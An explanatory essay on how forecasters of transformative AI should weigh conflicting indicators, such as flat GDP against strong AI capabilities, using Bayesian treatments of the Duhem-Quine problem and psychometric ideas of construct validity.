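# When to distrust an indicator and when to revise a belief in forecasting transformative AI

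## What is at stake when an indicator contradicts a belief about AI?

An indicator is a measured quantity that people use as evidence about something they cannot measure directly, as a doctor uses body temperature as evidence of infection. Forecasters of transformative AI (roughly, AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did) watch several indicators, including economic growth, scores on tests of AI systems, the length of tasks those systems can finish, and the speed of AI research. When a reading is unexpected, the forecaster may hold a mistaken belief about AI, the indicator may be faulty, or the assumption that led from the belief to the expected reading may be wrong. It is hard to tell which explanation is right, and people often choose the one that suits them.

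### Theorems and growth in late 2026

In late 2026, for example, AI systems write most of the code at the leading AI companies and prove famous theorems. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, cites the resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical problems with a million-dollar prize, as a sign that AI tools already speed up research.

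Economic growth looks fairly ordinary. US gross domestic product, the total value of what the country produces, grew at a brisk annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). But quarterly figures jump around. The chart in Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) shows growth of 4% in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2% in the fourth. For 2026 as a whole, the International Monetary Fund expected growth of 2.3% in the United States and 3.1% worldwide, down from 3.5% worldwide the year before, as Kurtenbach reported in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). Output per hour worked in American business rose 2.4% over the year to the third quarter, compared with an average of 2.2% since 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor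 Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

A sceptic concludes from these numbers that AI matters less than its makers claim. Sceptics can cite two notes from the investment firm Apollo, *No Signs of AI in the Productivity Data* and *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector*; the second puts the return to companies outside technology at zero. A believer, meaning someone who expects AI to transform the world soon, concludes from the same numbers that growth statistics are the wrong place to look. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo defended this view at the end of 2020 in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He argued that growth is an effect of advances in AI and may come well after the advances that matter most.

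### Three possible repairs

Suppose a child has been listless all day and a parent believes the child has an infection, but the thermometer shows a normal temperature of 36.8 °C. The parent can resolve this conflict in three ways.

- Revise the belief. The child has no infection and is only tired.
- Revise the indicator. The battery is low, or the child has just drunk iced water, so the number on the display is not the child's body temperature.
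- Revise the linking assumption. The parent took for granted that an infection would have raised the child's temperature by now. But the child had a dose of paracetamol an hour ago, and paracetamol brings a fever down. The thermometer works, the temperature really is normal, and the child is still ill.

A linking assumption is a claim that connects a belief to what an indicator should read if the belief is true, such as "an infected child runs a temperature". Philosophers of science call it an auxiliary hypothesis. People rarely state their linking assumptions, and so they tend to notice them only when a reading comes out wrong. The construct is the thing an indicator ought to reflect: body temperature for a thermometer, intelligence for an IQ test. (How to judge whether an indicator really does reflect its construct is the question of construct validity.)

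The parent's conclusion also depends on a prior, which is the probability a person gives to a claim before counting a new piece of evidence. A parent who knows that half the class is off sick has a higher prior for infection than one who knows that the child stayed up until midnight, so the two can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same reading of 36.8.

The choice of repair isn't just a matter of taste, because the parent can check the consequences of each one. If the thermometer is faulty, a second thermometer should show a different number. If paracetamol is hiding a fever, the child's temperature should climb in a few hours as the dose wears off. If the child was only tired, a night's sleep should help. More than one repair may be right, because the thermometer's battery can be low in a week when the child is well.

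### What the belief is a belief about

An indicator can contradict a belief about AI only if the belief is definite, and "AI is a big deal" is too vague. Ajeya Cotra gave an influential definition of transformative AI while working as a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an episode of the podcast AXRP about her forecasting report, she described it as software with as much impact on the world as the industrial or agricultural revolution, measured by whether it makes economic growth ten times faster. A world economy that grows 3% a year would instead grow about 30% a year, and would double in under three years rather than about twenty-five. An AI system that could do the work of nearly every scientist and engineer at low cost might qualify, but a very good customer-service chatbot would not.

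Under the fuller version of the definition, which Kokotajlo quotes, software is transformative if it would speed growth up tenfold assuming that people use it everywhere it would be profitable. They may take years to do so, and in that time transformative AI in Cotra's sense would exist while the growth figures stayed normal. Other writers leave growth out of the definition. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, defines transformative AI as AI powerful enough to bring about "a new, qualitatively different future".

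Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from modest to transformative effects, and forecasters disagree about how long it will last and how much of it outsiders will see. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test that uses world output. On his account, as Kokotajlo reports it, a takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A decade in which growth climbed from 3% to around 20% for a few years, and only then exploded, would contain a slow takeoff. ("Slow" is a relative term: no four years in history have looked like that.)

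A view about takeoff therefore works as a linking assumption. Someone who shares Christiano's expectation should see growth pick up well before the most dramatic changes, and should count ordinary growth as some evidence that those changes are not close. Someone who expects a fast takeoff should expect little warning from growth. The two can therefore draw different conclusions from ordinary growth in 2026 without either making a mistake. On any of these views, though, ordinary growth rules out that AI has already made the world economy grow ten times faster.

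### The repairs applied to growth

RAND's report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things that people conflate when they talk about advanced AI: what systems can do, how widely people deploy them, and how far society changes as a result. Growth statistics are direct evidence about the third but only indirect evidence about the first. A forecaster who believed that AI was already remaking the economy therefore has good reason to revise that belief. One who believed only that AI can now do a great deal of difficult intellectual work has much less reason to, because the theorems are direct evidence for that belief.

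The indicator can also be wrong. BEA first estimated third-quarter growth at 3.4%, then raised the figure by almost a percentage point a month later. Brown attributes the revision to consumer spending and to investment in AI infrastructure and software. GDP also counts what people pay for, so free legal advice from a chatbot adds little or nothing to it. Economists have disagreed about whether such errors could be large enough to hide a transformation.

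Most defenders of AI's importance, though, revise the assumption that links their belief to the indicator, usually by arguing that the effect is delayed. The entrepreneur Stephen Messer recalls getting nervous laughter when he asked a room full of technology founders why growth was not spiking if AI was as good as they said. In *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, Messer (2026) answers his own question by citing Robert Solow's 1987 remark that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Productivity growth picked up about a decade later. Messer expects AI to show up in the data faster than computers did, within five to eight years instead of fifteen.

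There is decent evidence that firms have so far made limited use of AI. Gao (2026), in *千亿美元砸向AI为何未能提升生产率？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their firms used AI, yet more than 80% of the executives saw no measurable effect on employment or productivity over three years. Two-thirds of the executives used AI tools themselves, for an average of an hour and a half a week. Gao also quotes the economist Nicholas Bloom, who says that steam engines, electric motors, computers and the internet had almost no visible effect on the wider economy in their first five years.

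Even without a delay, AI may fail to raise measured growth if something else pushes growth down at the same time, as happened in 2026. The IMF's forecast assumes a rise of nearly 41% in oil prices, and its economists think the AI boom is offsetting some of the damage. Growth would presumably have been lower without AI, but nobody can observe what it would have been.

Whether the indicator or its link to AI is at fault depends on what the indicator is meant to measure. If a forecaster treats GDP as a measure of AI's abilities, slow adoption makes it a bad measure. If the forecaster treats GDP as a measure of output, the measure is still sound, but slow adoption breaks the link between AI's abilities and output. The second approach seems cleaner because it puts everything about AI into the linking assumptions and states each one openly, so it can be tested.

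### Reasoning well and badly on either side

The choice between distrusting an indicator and revising a belief does not by itself make a sceptic or a believer right or wrong. Suppose a sceptic tests the claim that AI has already transformed ordinary business by asking what executives would report if it were true. When more than four-fifths of them report no measurable effect, the sceptic is right to lower their confidence in the claim. It would be a mistake to conclude that AI cannot do much, since the survey also found that the executives hardly use it. It is also a mistake to accept the second quarter's 2.2% growth at face value but dismiss the third quarter's 4.3% as data-centre construction, because any adjustment for construction has to apply in every quarter. Messer makes a reasonable case for that adjustment, arguing that a new data centre adds to GDP whether or not the AI inside it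 proves useful, and notes that underlying growth looks even flatter without that spending.

Kokotajlo published his version of the believer's case almost two years before ChatGPT, when there were no disappointing figures to explain away, and this counts strongly in its favour. He also gave reasons that do not depend on AI. For example, European powers had taken control of most of the Americas and of the world's oceans by 1700, long before world growth visibly accelerated. He conceded that things might go the other way, with growth picking up first. Messer's version is weaker in one respect, because he runs a company that sells AI and gains if investors are patient. Still, he names a number of years, so events can prove him wrong. If a believer invokes delay without naming a limit, no growth figure can count against the belief. The same is true if a believer called GDP irrelevant in the summer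 but in December cites the third quarter's productivity growth as proof because it was the fastest since 2020, at an annual rate of 4.9%.

In a more careful reading, Carollo and colleagues find that AI's effect on productivity across the whole economy appears small so far. They do not credit AI with the recent improvement in American productivity, most of which came before generative AI spread. They accept the indicator and still believe that AI will probably have large and lasting effects, but they expect them later because most firms use AI lightly or not at all. This explanation could be wrong. If firms come to use AI intensively and productivity still does not rise, light use will no longer explain the small effect.

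People can disagree after all this and still be reasoning properly. Sarma and colleagues observe that experts with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions, and that differing definitions account for only some of the gap. The linking assumptions probably account for a good deal more. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that they discuss, the median respondent expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047 but full automation of human labour only by 2116. Someone who thinks like that median respondent would not expect GDP to reveal much about AI's abilities for decades. (The wording of such questions can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years, so the exact gap deserves little weight.)

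### Three families of indicator, and the cost of a fixed habit

One family of indicators, which includes growth and productivity, measures economic output. These indicators are closest to what most people mean by a transformed world, but they may be the last to change, and how much they reveal about the approach of transformative AI is disputed. A second family tests capability. It includes benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scored answers, and time horizons, which are the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a given probability, usually 50%. These tests show progress early, but inferring anything about the economy from a high score requires several further assumptions. A third family measures how much using AI speeds up AI research. Sarma and colleagues consider this speedup the most relevant early sign of rapid gains, and one that AI companies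 can track far better than outsiders can.

They advise forecasters to combine several imperfect indicators instead of trusting one. That is sensible, but it also means that when the families of indicators disagree, as they do now, anyone who wants a particular answer can find an indicator that supports it and a respectable reason to doubt the others.

A forecaster who blames the metric whenever it contradicts their belief about AI can never learn from it. But if they never doubt a metric, they will change their forecast in response to bad data, such as a statistic that is later revised or a benchmark score inflated because the answers leaked into the training data.

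Governments face the same choice. Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners set triggers in advance for reconsidering their assumptions, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects unaided or automating more than half of AI research. Such a trigger is useful only if the measurement is sound and the people who set the trigger accept the result.

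## How does probability theory divide the blame between a belief and an indicator?

Probability theory has a rule for dividing the blame when an indicator contradicts a belief. A forecaster states how confident they are in the belief and in the assumption linking it to the indicator, and how likely the reading would be for each combination of the two being true or false. Forecasters may choose different starting numbers, but those numbers then determine how far each confidence should fall. Someone who blames an indicator for bad news also has to give less weight to good news from it.

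### What a failed prediction refutes

Suppose a forecaster holds the belief H, "AI is already transforming the economy", and the linking assumption A, "the statistics would show it by now". Together, H and A imply a surge in growth and productivity. But the statistics stay close to their usual trend. Logic alone shows only that at least one of H and A is false.

The physicist Pierre Duhem described this difficulty in the early twentieth century. He wrote that a physicist always tests a group of hypotheses at once, and that when a prediction fails, the experiment "does not designate which one should be changed". In 1951 the philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point from physics to all beliefs, including those of mathematics and logic. Philosophers now call the difficulty the Duhem-Quine problem.

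Blaming the assumption is sometimes right. *How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018), a psychologist's review of how beliefs survive contrary evidence, gives two examples from the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, Le Verrier blamed an unseen planet, and astronomers found Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, he blamed another unseen planet, Vulcan, which does not exist. Both explanations were logically possible, so a forecaster needs more than logic to tell such cases apart.

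### Updating the four combinations

H and A can each be true or false, which gives four combinations. The Bayesian answer to Duhem is to update all four together using Bayes's theorem, which describes how evidence changes probabilities. The forecaster gives each combination a prior probability, multiplies it by the chance of the observed reading if that combination were true, and divides each product by the sum of all four so that the results add up to 1.

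Here is an example with invented numbers. The forecaster gives H a prior of 0.7 and A a prior of 0.6, and treats them as independent, so learning whether one is true would not change the probability of the other. If H and A are both true, the chance of flat statistics is only 0.05. If AI is not transforming the economy but the statistics would show it if it were, the chance is 0.9. If the statistics would not show a transformation, they are probably flat whatever AI is doing, so the chance is 0.8 whether H is true or false.

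| Combination | Prior | Chance of flat statistics | Prior × chance | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H true, A true | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.021 | 0.04 |
| H true, A false | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.224 | 0.45 |
| H false, A true | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.162 | 0.32 |
| H false, A false | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.096 | 0.19 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.503 | 1.00 |

Adding the two combinations in which H is true gives H a probability of 0.49, down from 0.7. Adding the two in which A is true gives A a probability of 0.36, down from 0.6. The forecaster should therefore be less confident in both, and should consider a transformation about as likely as not.

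The split depends heavily on how much the forecaster trusted the link beforehand. With A at 0.95, the same flat statistics bring H down to 0.19. With A at 0.2, H falls only to 0.65, because someone who didn't expect the statistics to show anything learns little when they don't. The other inputs matter less. H stays between 0.42 and 0.54 if the forecaster makes any one of these changes: raising the 0.05 to 0.2, lowering the 0.9 to 0.7, or lowering the 0.8 for "H true, A false" to 0.6. So when a believer and a sceptic disagree about flat statistics, it is usually most useful for them to discuss A.

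The reading also makes the two claims dependent. Before it, A had a probability of 0.6 whether or not H was true. Afterwards, A has a probability of 0.63 if H is false but only 0.09 if H is true. A forecaster can keep believing in the transformation only by giving up almost all trust in the statistics as a sign of it.

The assumption that H and A start out independent is a simplification, and some explanations for flat statistics violate it. Slow adoption, the most common explanation, would make H false too. To defend H, a forecaster needs an explanation that could hold in an economy AI was already transforming, such as a failure to count free services.

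### Why the rivals matter

The philosopher Jon Dorling used this arithmetic to defend astronomers whose response to contrary evidence seems unreasonable. Astronomers had observed that the moon was gradually speeding up, and Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newton's theory predicted this. Scientists hailed the result as a triumph. John Couch Adams later found a mistake in the calculation, so theory and observation no longer agreed. The astronomers treated the disagreement as a minor embarrassment. They blamed an assumption that few had thought about, that other physical influences, such as tidal friction, were too small to matter.

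Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, gives a typical astronomer starting probabilities of 0.9 for Newton's theory and 0.6 for the assumption that the other influences were negligible. If both were true, the observation was impossible. If the assumption was false, the observation was about equally likely whether Newton was right or wrong. If the assumption was true and Newton was wrong, the observation was about fifty times less likely than if the assumption was false, because hardly any serious rival theory predicted a speeding up of the right size either. Multiplying the starting probability of each combination by the chance of the observation, in units of the smallest nonzero chance, gives 0 (both true), 18 (Newton right, assumption false), 0.06 (Newton wrong, assumption true) and 2 (both false). Newton's theory ends at 18/20.06, or 0.897,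 and the assumption ends at 0.06/20.06, or 0.003.

Dorling shows that Newton's theory survived mainly because the observation counted just as much against its rivals, not because the theory began as more probable than the assumption. If the theory starts at a probability of 0.6 and the assumption at 0.9, the theory falls only to 0.56, while the assumption falls to 0.067.

Believers in an AI transformation have no such protection, because sceptics expected flat statistics all along. Dorling draws the same contrast with the social sciences, where a theory usually has a plausible rival that predicted the awkward result. His example is Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism. Other theories had predicted that they would rise, so excuses for the failed prediction could not protect Marx's theory from serious damage.

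If flat statistics in the worked example were as surprising to a sceptic who trusts the link as to a believer who does, the 0.9 would become 0.05. H would then stay at exactly 0.7, and A would fall from 0.6 to 0.09. Similarly, if an agency reported that output had shrunk by 5% in a quarter of full employment, neither side would have expected it, so both should suspect the figures.

A failed prediction can even support the belief behind it. In an experiment by Einstein and Wander de Haas, the result differed by a factor of two from what their account of magnetism predicted. Physicists still counted it in the account's favour, because a result anywhere near that size would have been very unlikely without the tiny electric currents that the account proposed. Likewise, if a believer forecasts productivity growth of 4% and sceptics forecast 2%, growth of 3.5% should usually make the believer more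 confident.

### Strevens's formula and what it leaves out

Estimating how likely a reading would be if H were false is awkward, because "H is false" covers every alternative, including those nobody has thought of. In 2001 the philosopher Michael Strevens proposed a formula that avoids the estimate. He assumed that a failed prediction affects H only by showing that H and A are not both true. The new probability of H is then

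P(H after) = P(H) × (1 − P(A given H)) ÷ (1 − P(A given H) × P(H)).

In the worked example this gives 0.7 × 0.4 ÷ 0.58, or 0.48, close to the 0.49 from the full calculation. With A at 0.2 both methods give 0.65, but with A at 0.95 the formula gives 0.10 and the full calculation gives 0.19. The formula treats flat statistics as impossible when H and A are both true, whereas the example gives them a 0.05 chance. That small chance matters when A is almost certain, because H is then very unlikely to be true with A false.

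Under this formula, a failed prediction always lowers the probability of H. The drop is larger when the forecaster trusted the link more and smaller when H was well established. The formula does not depend on how well H's rivals predicted the reading.

Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that Strevens's simplification assumes much more than it appears to. Once the reading has ruled out H and A both being true, the formula is correct only if the reading is exactly as likely when H is true and A is false as when H is false. The worked example nearly meets this condition, with chances of 0.8 and 0.86. The moon example does not, because the observation was about two and a half times more likely if Newton's theory was true and the assumption false than if Newton's theory was false. Strevens's formula would therefore give Newton's theory a probability of 0.78, while Dorling's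 calculation gives 0.897.

Strevens himself noted that the formula fails when the evidence bears on H in some other way. Gershman adopts the formula and treats such cases as probably rare, but they include Dorling's main example. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis* (2024) compares the two treatments and also prefers Dorling's. The full calculation seems better for AI forecasting, since sceptics usually say what they expect the statistics to show. The formula is a useful check when they don't.

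### When protecting a strong belief is rational

Gershman argues that the rule can require a person to keep a belief and blame the evidence, even though this can look stubborn. Take two forecasters who both put A at 0.6, a believer with H at 0.95 and a sceptic with H at 0.2, and give them the same flat statistics. The believer's probability for H falls to 0.89 and the sceptic's to 0.09. The believer's trust in the link (A) drops to 0.15, while the sceptic's barely moves, to 0.58. Both have reasoned correctly from their starting probabilities, and both now think H less likely than before, but they are slightly further apart on H and now also disagree about how far to trust the statistics.

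The physicist E. T. Jaynes made a similar point in his textbook on probability, in a passage reproduced in the blog post *converging and diverging views* (2009). He showed that, contrary to a common expectation, probability theory does not guarantee that people who receive the same information will gradually come to agree. In practice, he argued, people learn only that somebody has claimed something, and their response depends on how far they trust the source. Jaynes thought scientists agree quickly because they trust one another's reports, whereas in politics almost everyone suspects almost every source.

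Gershman argues that a belief is robust in this way when the person has strong prior confidence in it and has alternative assumptions available that make the conflicting evidence likely. He thinks people often meet the second condition because they consider only a few explanations at a time and expect each to predict events almost exactly. For forecasters, this means that a specific account of what the data miss protects a belief much more than a vague suspicion that they miss something. In the worked example, if the believer's reasons for distrusting the statistics were so vague that they made flat figures only 0.4 likely instead of 0.8, the probability of H would fall to 0.34.

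A replacement assumption also needs evidence of its own. Gershman notes that a new assumption can protect a hypothesis only if it had an appreciable probability to begin with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* shows that when independent evidence favours the original assumption, replacing it can save a hypothesis from outright refutation but still leave it much less well supported than its rival.

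None of this shows that people who cling to beliefs are reasoning well. Gershman says that motivated reasoning could also explain many of the findings he reviews, and he regards the question as open. The believer's 0.95 legitimately protects H only if it came from evidence other than the statistics, such as what AI systems can demonstrably do. The calculation would protect H just as much if the 0.95 came from wanting AI to matter.

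### The price of blaming the indicator

Suppose the statistics later surge. The chance of a surge is 0.95 if H and A are both true, 0.1 if only A is true, and 0.2 if A is false, since each is 1 minus the chance of flat statistics.

One forecaster has had no reason to doubt the statistics and still puts A at 0.6. If H is true, the chance of a surge is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.65. If H is false, it is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.14. The likelihood ratio is 0.65/0.14, or about 4.6, so this forecaster should raise the probability of H from 0.7 to 0.92.

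A forecaster who has already seen the flat statistics updates differently on a surge. They kept H at 0.49 mainly by concluding that the statistics would not show a transformation, so they give A a probability of only 0.09 if H is true. The chance of a surge is now 0.26 if H is true and 0.14 if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 1.9. The surge raises H from 0.49 to 0.65, still below the 0.7 they began with. Because they have decided that the statistics do not register AI's effects, they have to suspect that something else caused the surge.

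A forecaster who distrusts the flat statistics should also discount the surge. Applying the full ratio of 4.6 to 0.49 would give 0.82 instead of 0.65. A forecaster who did not lower H after the flat statistics, and then accepted the surge at full value, would reach 0.92.

This last policy is incoherent. Before any reading arrives, the forecaster gives a flat result a probability of 0.503 and a surge a probability of 0.497. If they stay at 0.7 after a flat result and rise to 0.92 after a surge, their expected probability after the reading is 0.81. But the probabilities someone expects to hold after seeing evidence must average out to the one they hold now, which is 0.7 in this case.

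Sceptics face the same constraint. Someone who dismisses a surge because growth statistics hardly respond to AI, and so gives A a probability of 0.2, must also accept that flat statistics are only weak evidence against H. With A at 0.6, flat statistics multiply the odds on H (the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false) by 0.41. With A at 0.2, they multiply the odds by 0.79, a much smaller reduction.

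The calculation treats A as the same assumption at both dates, but sometimes it isn't. A believer may have said that the statistics would not show AI's effects *yet*, in which case a surge after the delay can count at nearly full weight. But someone who accepts Messer's range of five to eight years cannot give much weight to a surge that comes well before it, and a believer who names no period has no basis for giving any particular surge full weight.

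A further favourable report can also slightly lower the probability of a hypothesis by making its source seem less reliable. In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann model an instrument that is either perfectly reliable or no better than a random device, so each report changes the probability that the instrument is reliable as well as the probability of the hypothesis. Suppose both probabilities start at 0.5, and an unreliable instrument gives a favourable report 90% of the time regardless of the facts. Suppose also that each test looks for something that has a probability of 0.3 if the hypothesis is true and 0.1 if it is false. One favourable report raises the probability of the hypothesis to 0.55, but a second from the same instrument, on a different test, lowers it to 0.52. Even if the hypothesis is true, a reliable instrument would give two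 favourable reports only 9% of the time, compared with 81% for an unreliable one, so the probability that the instrument is reliable has fallen to 0.06.

A run of favourable results from one AI vendor's surveys of its own customers could work in the same way. The effect arises only when the results come from a single, untrusted source and the tests would probably fail even if the hypothesis were true. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a favourable second report from an independent instrument always makes the hypothesis more probable.

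### Does the method only restate the numbers fed into it?

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo thinks that the Bayesian treatment does not solve Duhem's problem at all. In *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes* (1996), she compares Dorling's reconstruction to a homework exercise in which the student is given the scientists' conclusion and must find probabilities that produce it. If the probabilities for Newton's theory and the assumption were swapped, the same theorem would put the blame on Newton's theory instead. The theorem cannot settle which probabilities are right, so finding the error still depends on how they are chosen. She also doubts the probability of 0.9 for Newton's theory, which leaves only 0.1 for all its rivals, including those nobody had yet imagined.

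Mayo adds that failing to establish the assumption is different from having evidence against it. Astronomers who had only weak evidence that tidal friction was negligible could say that the observation did not yet count against Newton, but their evidence did not justify near-certainty that friction was to blame, which is what a probability of 0.003 implies. The same objection applies to the worked example, where the forecaster's trust in the link falls from 0.6 to 0.36 although nobody has examined any statistics.

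Mayo's alternative is to test the assumption separately, by methods that do not depend on anyone's opinion of the theory. When one set of photographs from the 1919 solar eclipse did not match Einstein's prediction, Arthur Eddington and others argued from the data that a distorted mirror was responsible. Mayo notes that Eddington's enthusiasm for Einstein made his opponents more suspicious but had no bearing on whether the mirror was distorted.

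Much of this is right. A forecaster's verdict on an indicator isn't justified just because the forecaster can produce four probabilities that yield it, especially if they chose the numbers after seeing the reading. The philosopher John Earman found the Bayesian treatment illuminating but agreed that it is not a solution, and called it a "highly qualified success".

But Dorling answers the worry about arbitrary inputs by varying them. Raising the starting probability of the assumption about the moon from 0.6 to 0.99 still leaves Newton's theory at 0.75 and the assumption at 0.165, so people who disagree a good deal about the inputs can reach the same conclusion. The conclusion about AI and flat statistics is more sensitive, since the probability of H ends up anywhere from 0.19 to 0.65 depending on A. A forecaster who runs the numbers learns that their conclusion rests on one assumption they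 may never have checked.

The constraint on blaming an indicator also holds despite Mayo's objection that the theorem only restates its inputs, because it does not depend on having the right probabilities. Someone who lowers A when the statistics are flat and restores it when they surge contradicts themselves, whatever numbers they started with.

The separate tests she recommends enter the calculation as evidence about A. Suppose researchers checked whether official statistics had registered comparable changes in the past, and found a result about thirteen times as likely if A is true as if it is false. That would raise A from 0.6 to 0.95, and the flat statistics would then leave H at 0.19 instead of 0.49. The order of the two discoveries makes no difference, so a believer who has already blamed the statistics and then learns that they work has to lower H to 0.19 as well.

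## What makes an indicator a valid measure?

A forecaster who doubts an indicator needs evidence about it other than the disputed reading. Psychologists have long faced this problem because they have no equivalent of a standard weight for checking an intelligence test or an anxiety questionnaire. They therefore ask about construct validity, the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting an indicator as a measure of a construct such as anxiety. They disagree about what that evidence should be, partly because they disagree about what a construct is.

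### Constructs and the laws that define them

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, argued that a construct gets its meaning from the laws that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe. They called this system of laws a nomological network. A test measures the construct to the extent that its scores behave as the network predicts.

In a made-up example, students' scores on a test have a correlation of 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 means two quantities rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means there is no such pattern.) The test might measure anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition. Further studies find that the scores correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, and 0.55 with how badly a painful electric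 shock disrupts the student's thinking. The scores hardly correlate with social class or career aims, though a measure of ambition should. These results make anxiety a much better interpretation than ambition.

An indicator can become more trustworthy than the standard first used to validate it. People once judged temperature by touch, and they initially accepted the mercury thermometer because it roughly agreed with touch. But different observers also got similar readings from it, and it gave nearly the same melting point for every sample of a material. Physicists later explained why mercury expands when heated. People now trust a thermometer even when a room feels colder than the reading. Similarly, psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's intelligence test because it agreed with schoolteachers' judgements, and later came to trust the test over the teachers.

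Cronbach and Meehl write that when a prediction fails, "any link in the chain may be wrong". The test may not measure the construct, the theory may be mistaken, or the experiment may have been badly designed. Between the test and the theory, the researcher should blame the one with the weaker record, but they thought that in most of psychology neither record was clearly stronger.

They allowed researchers to repair the network, for example by splitting anxiety into two kinds, but only if the researchers then tested the repair on new data. Without that rule, anyone could adjust a theory to fit the results that had contradicted it. When a test and a theory disagree, the test's inventor may privately blame the theory, but they warned that "this way lies delusion" unless the inventor goes on to do research with a better theory.

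The network also has to be public. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for physical attacks and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it doesn't. Forecasters have the same problem with "AI capability". One may mean what a system can do with expert help and unlimited computing, while another may mean what an ordinary office worker gets out of it. They will keep disagreeing about a benchmark until they notice that they are using the term differently.

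Cronbach and Meehl gave more weight to varied predictions than to many similar ones. One personality scale, built to identify a type of psychopathic patient, also gave high scores to Minnesota hunters who had carelessly shot someone, professional actors, and teenagers whose classmates thought them irresponsible. Clinicians who knew the scale would have expected all of these results, though no simple description of behaviour covers both the hunters and the actors. An AI benchmark that predicts only other benchmarks of the same kind has much weaker evidence of validity.

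Evidence of this sort can sometimes put limits on how much of a test reflects its construct. Suppose that creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and that a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so at least 16% of the reliable variation in the creativity scores does not reflect creativity. If the scores also correlate 0.60 with scores on an inventive puzzle, then 36% is a tentative lower bound on the share that does reflect creativity. The true share probably lies between 36% and 84%. That range is wide, but it is more useful than a verdict that the test "is valid".

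### What a table of correlations can reveal

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned part of this idea into a practical check. Every test combines a trait, such as honesty, with a method, such as ratings by classmates. Two scores may agree because they reflect the same trait or because they share a method. To tell which, a researcher has to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and compare all the correlations.

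One of their examples uses tests of mechanical and electrical knowledge, each given once in words and once in pictures. The figures in brackets show each test's reliability, which is roughly how consistent its results are.

| | Mechanical, words | Electrical, words | Mechanical, pictures | Electrical, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical, words | (0.89) | | | |
| Electrical, words | 0.63 | (0.71) | | |
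| Mechanical, pictures | 0.61 | 0.45 | (0.82) | |
| Electrical, pictures | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.64 | (0.67) |

The two mechanical tests correlate at 0.61 and the two electrical tests at 0.51, so different methods of measuring the same knowledge agree to some extent, which Campbell and Fiske called convergent validity. Both correlations are higher than those between tests that share neither subject nor format (0.49 and 0.45), though the electrical one is only slightly above 0.49.

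The tests do worse on discriminant validity, which requires measures of different things to differ. Scores for mechanical and electrical knowledge correlate at 0.63 when both tests use words and 0.64 when both use pictures. Someone's mechanical score in words therefore predicts their electrical score in words slightly better than their mechanical score in pictures. Campbell and Fiske report one estimate that question format accounted for about a fifth of the systematic variation in scores and subject matter for little more than a tenth.

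About 61% of the variation was common to all four tests, and they thought nobody could interpret it yet. It might reflect experience in an industrial workshop, which teaches both subjects, but it might equally reflect the multiple-choice format or how hard people tried. Telling these explanations apart would require more varied methods and less closely related subjects.

In one of the worse cases, a study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Similarly, if a company asks its engineers how much faster AI makes them and how much it improves their code, the answers may agree mainly because the same people answered both questions on the same form at the same time.

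A test can also be invalid because it correlates too strongly with tests of something else. The memory, comprehension and vocabulary sections of the George Washington Social Intelligence Test correlated between 0.23 and 0.31 with one another, but between 0.31 and 0.48 with the matching sections of a test of general mental alertness. The test therefore did not distinguish social intelligence from ordinary intelligence. Likewise, if scores on an AI "planning" benchmark and a "reasoning" benchmark always rise and fall together, a forecaster should hesitate to count them as two pieces of evidence.

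When two methods disagree, the one with the more agreeable result is not necessarily valid. Campbell and Fiske point out that neither method may measure the trait, that only one may, or that there may be no single trait and each method measures something different. They preferred inspecting the whole table to computing a summary statistic. Statisticians have since built models to separate trait from method, but *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, a recent attempt to modernise the framework, notes that these models often fail to reach a solution and that researchers disagree about which version to use.

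### Validating an interpretation

Samuel Messick, in the 1980s and 1990s, and later Michael Kane shifted the focus of validation from the test itself to the interpretation and use of its scores. The same score may justify one conclusion but not another. This is now the standard professional view, and the American standards for educational and psychological testing treat validity as how well the evidence supports a particular interpretation of a score for a particular purpose. Messick also counted the social consequences of using a test as part of validity, but many critics consider them a separate matter.

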